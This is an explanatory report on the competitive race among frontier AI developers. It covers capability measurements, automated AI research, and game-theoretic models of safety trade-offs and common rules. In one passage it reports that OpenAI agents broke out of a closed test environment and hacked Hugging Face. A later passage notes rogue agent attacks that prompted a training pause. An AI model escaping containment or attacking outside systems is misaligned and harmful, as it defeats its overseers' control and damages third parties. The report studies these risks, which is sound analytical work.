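# Core dynamics of the race to superintelligence and what they mean for work on AI risk

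## The race to superintelligence and the concepts needed to analyse it

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field of intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but a handful of companies are trying to, and the governments of the United States and China treat the outcome as a matter of national power, which is why commentators speak of a race. This race differs from ordinary business competition because a competitor that loses control of a very capable system could harm its rivals and people outside the race as well as itself.

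In AI policy, "frontier developers" are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Four lead in the United States: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* names the same four as the top AI companies. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot follow some months behind. As far as the public knows, neither the American nor the Chinese government trains a frontier model of its own. Both influence the race through rules on chips, electricity and the release of models, and both have a large economic stake in it. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a decision by one or two companies to slow down would affect the whole economy.

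### What the models can do in late 2026

The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them as quickly as they can. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "time horizon" as the task length at which that chance is 50%.

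The horizon of the best Claude model rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year.

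METR compares models with capable newcomers who lack background knowledge of the project, on tasks that are tidier than most real work, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can take over 27 hours of somebody's job. The length of the horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

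Models do worse where no program can check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI capability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). Even here, the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

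### How much AI research AI now does

How much of AI research has been automated depends on the measure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, but code is the easiest part to hand over. On a more demanding measure, which Anthropic released in September, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and handle 79% of checks on training runs, but they fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated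 "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The best evidence on whether all this makes AI improve faster comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains how uncertain that estimate is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if one adds other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence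 that METR found most informative.

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), doubling the overall pace of AI progress would imply a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs count equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Cotra settles on about tenfold because easy ideas also run out sooner at a faster pace. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. The model behind the estimate is very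 simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same, with less and less human work. Anthropic uses the term only for the end state, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says it has not reached that point. The process is under way by the first, looser definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

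Until recently, AI companies competed mainly over products. A better chatbot won customers and revenue, which paid for the chips and staff to build a better model a year or more later. Rivals had time to copy whatever worked. Once models do AI research, the developer with the best model also has the best research workforce, and it can improve faster for that reason alone. Its lead (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability) might then grow instead of shrinking. In the extreme case, it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

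AI systems also become harder to control in the same period. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people no longer understand what they are supervising. Human review of code is already a bottleneck at the company, which gives it a constant incentive to review less.

Several things could slow the loop. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that cannot be sped up limits the whole, so if a tenth of research stays at human speed, research as a whole can go at most ten times faster. The part most likely to stay at human speed is judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested this judgement in models using 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's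 suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So models can often catch a mistake, but they do not yet match good human judgement. Chips and electricity could also run short. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

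### Two developers, two choices

Game theory offers a compact way to see what such a contest does to the people in it. Suppose that developers A and B each choose to be careful or fast. A careful developer tests and repairs each model before using it to build the next one, and a fast developer skips much of that. The payoffs have four parts, and the numbers are only illustrative:

- Superintelligence is worth 5 to each developer, whoever builds it.
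- Arriving first is worth a further 6, which the two share equally if they arrive together. This is the first-mover advantage: what a competitor gains by arriving first, beyond what it would get by arriving second.
- Being careful costs 1. This is the safety cost: the time, computing power, revenue or capability that a developer gives up to make a model safer.
- If one developer goes fast, each of them loses 3 in expected damage, and if both go fast, each loses 4. This is the shared hazard: the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every competitor, whoever causes it. The second fast developer adds little to it, since one catastrophe is enough.

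The shared hazard has a small precedent from the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where other developers share their models. Martin considers this one of the causes of that autumn's alarm.

Adding the values gives Developer A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric. In the right-hand column, the only change is that arriving first is worth 2 instead of 6.

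| Choices | A's payoff if arriving first is worth 6 | A's payoff if arriving first is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 7 | 5 |
| A fast, B careful | 8 | 4 |
| A careful, B fast | 1 | 1 |
| Both fast | 4 | 2 |

With an advantage of 6, A does better by going fast whether B is careful (8 against 7) or fast (4 against 1). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 4 each, although they would have got 7 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each gain by informing on the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had informed. "Both fast" is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing its own choice alone.

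With an advantage of 2, going fast is no longer better than being careful against a careful rival (4 versus 5), though it is still better against a fast one (2 versus 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but can each catch only a hare alone. It has two equilibria, "both careful" and "both fast", and which one results depends on what each developer expects the other to do. On these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

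Raising the expected damage can turn the first game into the second, just as shrinking the winner's prize can. If the advantage stays at 6 but the expected damage rises by 2, to 5 for one fast developer and 6 for two, a lone fast developer gets 6, when it would have got 7 by being careful. Two companies with identical commercial prospects can therefore be in different games, or believe they are, because they disagree about the danger.

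### Why a strategist needs to know which game it is

In a stag hunt, neither developer has a reason to stop being careful if it can see that the other is being careful, so the useful work is inspection, open communication and shared evidence about the hazard. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance makes matters worse, because a developer that knows its rival is being careful gains by going fast. Somebody then has to change the payoffs so that both developers have a reason to be careful.

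The usual proposal is a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor. Suppose a government fines any developer that goes fast. In the left-hand column, a fine of 2 cuts the reward for going fast alone from 8 to 6, which turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of 4 makes careful the better choice whatever the rival does, but if inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the expected fine falls from 4 to 2. Under unilateral restraint, one developer or state slows down while its rivals remain free to go fast. If a rival does go fast, the restrained party gets 1 in either column.

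The companies' own statements do not settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Martin writes that they see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it, but wanting such assurance is characteristic of a stag hunt. Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same also fits a stag hunt. In the same document, however, Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead, and that incentive fits a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say it would slow down if others did, in the hope that its rivals would slow down first.

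The real race also has more than two players and more than one move. If three rivals are each 80% likely to be careful, the chance that all three are careful is only about half. Repeated rounds encourage caution, because a developer that cheats on one model can face retaliation over the next, but they help less if the players suspect that recursive self-improvement will make an upcoming round the last. States compete as well as companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes both as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

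### Five views and the questions that divide them

Proposals for a joint slowdown take two forms. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, while a moratorium is an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence. People who study the race disagree on whether either is wise, and their positions fall roughly into five groups. The first group sees competition as a trap that no developer can escape alone and that only binding rules can end. The second expects the race to continue whatever they do, and concludes that a careful developer should stay at the front. The third focuses on the United States and China, and believes that slowing down would hand China the lead. The fourth argues that racing is self-defeating, because a winner that cuts corners may lose control of the superintelligence it builds. The fifth thinks the race is overstated, because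 superintelligence is either less valuable or further away than those racing suppose.

They disagree on five questions. Do developers hurry because of profit, rivalry or the fear of falling behind? How much is being first worth, and how long does a lead last? What does a developer give up by doing safety work? Could a joint slowdown hold when each party might gain by cheating? And does technical safety work reduce the risk during a race, or do developers use the added safety to go faster?

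## The view that competition is a trap only binding rules can end

People who hold this view think frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer a slower, more careful race, but none can slow down while its rivals keep going, so good intentions change little until a rule binds all of them.

### Why competition wears down safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by making their products more dangerous. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why AI might be different in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them, which sets a minimum standard of safety. These pressures are weak in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, and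 much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Regulators lack expertise, companies can move to another country, and no company or insurer could pay for a large enough disaster.

Without a binding minimum safety standard, developers can trade safety for speed. If one company cuts its testing to get ahead, its rivals expect to fall behind and cut theirs too. They all end up in roughly the positions they started from, but with riskier systems. In the worst case, they cut so much that even the winner barely benefits from winning.

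Askell and colleagues also work out when a company has reason to be careful. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Let a be its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone goes fast, and d if both go fast. It should be careful if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Anything that raises p, a or b, or lowers c or d, therefore helps. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma (7, 1, 8 and 4), the left side is smaller for every value of p, so trust alone is not enough. A fine for going fast helps by lowering c and d.

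The three researchers are more cautious about solutions than about the problem. They recommend joint safety research, outside oversight and correcting false beliefs about rivals, and they think an industry can sometimes regulate itself. Their two examples suggest that self-regulation works better when a government backs it. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because the nuclear body works with a public regulator that can impose penalties. They also concede that being first may be worth little in AI, which would give companies less reason to cut corners.

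Competition can even improve safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear some of the cost when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the AI model's developer to invest more in safety. But the paper's model leaves out catastrophic risk, which a developer's customers cannot make it pay for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have adopted common voluntary measures, but there is limited evidence so far that these work in the long run.

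### What the employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 share the diagnosis. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They worry that automated research could make AI systems too capable for anyone to understand or control. Governments and companies may then need extra time, and at present they have no way to get it.

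The statement's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not call for a slowdown yet, set a speed limit or commit the signatories' employers to anything, so people can sign it without believing that only binding rules can work. Leo Gao of OpenAI comes close to the full view in a personal comment, writing that no actor is willing to stop alone and that survival depends on coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

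### A race that rewards skimping

The best-known formal model of the trap is older than any of today's frontier models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has five steps:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
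3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The quantity e is the "enmity" between teams, though it need not involve hatred. An enmity of 0.4 means a team finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). If the maximum capability μ is large, skill usually decides who wins the race, and if it is small, skimping on safety does.

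Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing (1 − e)s, so the extra chance is worth ε·se/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at

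s = μ/(en),

or they take full precautions if this number is 1 or more.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because a team that is unlikely to win loses little by being reckless. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0% and 60%. No team gains by cutting safety, since all of them cut it equally and each still wins with probability 1/n. A rule requiring full safety from every team would therefore remove the danger without changing any team's chance of winning.

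Letting developers see how close their rivals are can make disaster more likely if nothing limits how they respond. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and how careful it can be depends on its lead in capability, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to choose a level just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing, so overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, which means it takes less care when the race is closer. With μ and e still at 1, public information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five.

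A binding agreement could also reduce the enmity instead of fixing the level of safety. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which companies pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, so that losing the race is less bad for them. Suppose they pledge half, and each regards the money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20% for two teams that do not know their capabilities. The clause applies only if every competitor signs it. Its weak point is enforcement, because a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world may be able to ignore a contract.

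Rules can also be counterproductive. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who copy whichever strategy is doing well. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If they move 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, regulation helps only when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose to be careful anyway. Below it, the competitors as a group gain by taking the risk, so a rule against it hurts them. But this calculation counts only the competitors' gains, and people outside the race might well object to a 30% risk of catastrophe.

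### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model time, so it cannot show how long a race would take or how much a delay would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

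Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later stage. A slower developer therefore knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends longer there. Gan sums the danger into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The "value of a month", V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. Lowering H by 0.01 raises everyone's chance of escaping catastrophe by about 1%, which makes it directly comparable to a 1% loss of money.

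Now consider one of three equally advanced developers deciding whether to take an extra month. The delay costs it something in two ways:

- **Waiting.** Money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate r of 0.25% a month, the delay costs 0.25% of what the developer expects to gain.
- **Falling behind.** Some of the value goes to whichever developer becomes the commercial leader. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies them by about 2.5, while falling one month behind two level rivals lowers the chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. This is a loss of one twentieth. The prize makes up half of the total value at stake (π = 0.5), so the loss costs the developer half of 5%, or 2.5%. The general formula is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of developers.

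The month therefore costs 2.75% in all. In return, the hazard falls by only V/N, because the other two developers have not slowed down. The developer accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes and the only loss is the 0.25% from waiting. The hazard falls by the whole of V, and the hurdle drops to r, one thirty-third of what it was. A month's delay that removes, say, 2% of hazard would therefore be well worth it if all three waited, though none of them would accept it alone.

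In the model, racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% probability. That share is enough only because computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months. In practice, the rule would be close to a moratorium for the first few years. A rule that may delay developers by at most 12 months still leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

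The slow pace would not last without enforcement. Once everyone has slowed down, another month is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% each developer would demand on its own, so each would gain by speeding up again. A voluntary pledge therefore fails in this model, and a limit that one developer adopts alone achieves only about a quarter of what the same limit achieves when it binds everyone.

This conclusion depends partly on how Gan sets up the game. Each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so nobody can punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time, and in some conditions both pause without government intervention. They do so while their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle, and pausing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The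 claim that only binding rules can end the trap is therefore not true in general, though it may still be true for companies that cannot see what their rivals are doing.

### The prize and the uncounted hazard

Two forces separate the racing developers from the common rule. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Removing the forces one at a time gives two intermediate cases:

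| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the uncounted hazard. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the uncounted hazard first cuts the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard will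 give up a private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize, only if slowing down removes three times as much hazard as it would have to for a developer that counts all of it.

Removing either force would solve most of the problem, which is encouraging for policy. Governments could shrink what the winner gets, as a windfall clause would, or hold each developer responsible for all the danger it creates. Liability law is the usual tool for the second option, but it works poorly here because a catastrophe could leave nobody to sue or be sued.

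Gan repeats the exercise with a less dangerous technology, one with a 25% probability of catastrophe at racing speed. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if it goes first and 20% if it goes second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted hazard becomes the larger problem. The gap also shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

### More developers, or no secrets

Adding competitors makes the trap worse. In Gan's model the hurdle is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each newcomer gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each developer counts as its own. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%, and four developers spend everything on capability research except the 5% reserved for safety. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers share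 it. If each newcomer instead brings its own hazard, individual developers may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result from a different starting point. Their companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off as a result. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In much the same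 way, a shared catastrophe doesn't affect each racer's choice in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), however many racers there are.

The critical number also matters for proposals to restrict computing power. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few companies, the extra resources can reduce the risk, because developers put some of them into safety. In that case, limiting chips could increase the risk. The researchers suggest combining fewer competitors with more support for each, or a cautious public project that encourages private developers to slow down as well.

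Another way to end the race would be for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately and in full. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also move everyone's arrival date and everyone's hazard by the same fraction, 1/N, so developers would no longer give the hazard less weight than the time saved. The hurdle would fall to r, just as it does under a common rule, and research would slow to the same 0.06% of computing power without anyone setting a limit.

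This differs from the public information in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learn how capable their rivals are but do not become equally capable. It is also far from "open source" in the usual sense, since real releases come late, which gives the publisher a head start, and companies keep some of their research private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The model covers only the risk of losing control over AI, not the harm people might do with published capabilities.

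### How far the assumptions fix the answer

Gan describes the numbers as an illustration, and many of the striking ones are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses that judgement to calculate how quickly safety research reduces risk. The discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% research share are also assumptions.

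Nobody measured κ either. Gan chose the value at which three racing developers would devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. The 8.3% hurdle follows from this assumed speed of the race, so it is not independent evidence that developers race that fast. If a head start mattered half as much, the developers would devote only 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

The outcome under a common rule depends on whether more time improves safety, not on κ. If people learned nothing from safety research, extra months would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The main finding about the contest is fairly robust by comparison. Across Gan's checks, which vary one assumption at a time, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap, but it closes only 35% at a catastrophe probability of 15%.

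If the model's probability of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted hazard are enough to make developers spend more than 50% on capability research, even without competition. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10% for catastrophe, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's. At 5%, one more month at racing speed removes only 0.31% of hazard, barely more than the 0.25% that everyone loses by waiting, so developers acting together would slow down only a little.

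The case for a strong common rule therefore holds only if the danger is large and waiting reduces it. But the common rule in this model serves only the developers' interests. It doesn't account for customers' gains from earlier AI or the rest of the world's losses in a catastrophe. If those losses outweigh those gains, a government should want a slower pace than the developers would choose together.

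### Whether common rules protect incumbents

The main political objection is that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. When a dominant company shapes regulation to its own advantage, this is called "regulatory capture". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to Fortune (2026), the alleged strategy is to use fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, eliminating competition from startups and open-source models.

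The objection does not depend on Anthropic having bad motives. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that Sacks accepted Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but said its proposals would still build "moats" around the big companies.

The theory gives this objection some support. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help. The common rule in Gan's model is defined as the pace that maximises the developers' joint payoff, which is also what a cartel would seek. Gan wants competition authorities to distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting the companies from competition law would be harmless.

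Anthropic replies that the rules it supports place the greatest burden on companies like itself. According to a post archived by The Code, it wants pacing to limit the most advanced models while letting others catch up. Lawfare notes that two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that this protects them.

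A company's support for a rule is little evidence of whether the rule is good. A monopolist would support a rule that keeps out rivals, but a company caught in the trap would also support one that binds its rivals as well as itself, because, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace. It is more useful to ask which companies a rule would slow down. Licences and paperwork cost about the same for a company of any size, so they hurt small ones most, whereas a limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders. The public can also accept regulation without accepting the rules the industry proposes. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

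If a rule exempts followers and slows only the leaders, the followers catch up, and the race then has more competitors with smaller gaps between them. The models predict the least caution under these conditions. The rule would therefore have to bind each follower as it reached the frontier, including followers in other countries.

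## The view that a careful developer should stay at the front

No law yet holds every frontier developer to a common pace, so a company that fears superintelligence has to decide whether to stop or to stay among the leaders and use that position to make the whole field safer. Anthropic has taken the second course since its founding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended that choice in two essays in the autumn of 2026, while also calling on the industry to slow down.

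### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) assumes that others will build the technology if Anthropic does not. He argues that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers start to compete on safety in what Amodei calls a "race to the top".

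In the follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that building AI carries no fixed chance of disaster. He says the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company could also lower the risk from its rivals' models in three ways. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, they may copy its practices to compete for staff, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry.

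Amodei's best evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

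This is one executive's recollection, and "X" could be anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates may praise X to look like a good fit for Anthropic, whether or not they care about it. This could lead rivals to overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

### Leading also speeds up the field

Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over other companies' practices, but its lead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz responds that if a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place, it has less reason to lead. And if even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires, getting rivals to adopt somewhat better practices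 does not justify drawing them into a faster race.

The two sides would have to agree on how much the chance of a good outcome depends on who builds superintelligence. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic with illustrative numbers: an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. With those numbers, dropping out of the race looks like a bad bet.

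These numbers leave out the acceleration. Let p be Anthropic's chance of getting there first, let u be the improvement in its rivals' chance of success because they copy its practices, and let d be the amount by which its presence in the race lowers everyone's chance. Staying in is better than dropping out if

d < 20p + (1 − p)u,

with d and u in percentage points. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning and its rivals copy nothing, staying in is worthwhile only if the acceleration costs less than 6.7 points. If copying improves the rivals' chance by 5 points, the limit rises to 10. The less likely Anthropic is to win, the more its case depends on u, which is to say on whether safety practices really spread.

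### Which practices spread

Written safety frameworks are the strongest example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. The International AI Safety Report counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

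Competition for staff cannot fully explain these changes. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and developers also made their Seoul promises to governments. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly critical essay, CA23 (2026) still accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

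Other cases are harder to interpret. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make biological weapons, and OpenAI added comparable protections to its ChatGPT agent two months later. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, or its models may have reached the same dangerous capability at about the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause in training. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. Alarm over agents that attacked other systems seems a more likely cause here than competition for recruits.

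Developers have also copied each other's exceptions. In a note added to its policy in October 2024, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

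Each exception is reasonable by itself, because a safeguard does less good if the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. But together the exceptions make every company's precautions depend partly on the least careful competitor, which is the pattern the previous group expects from a trap.

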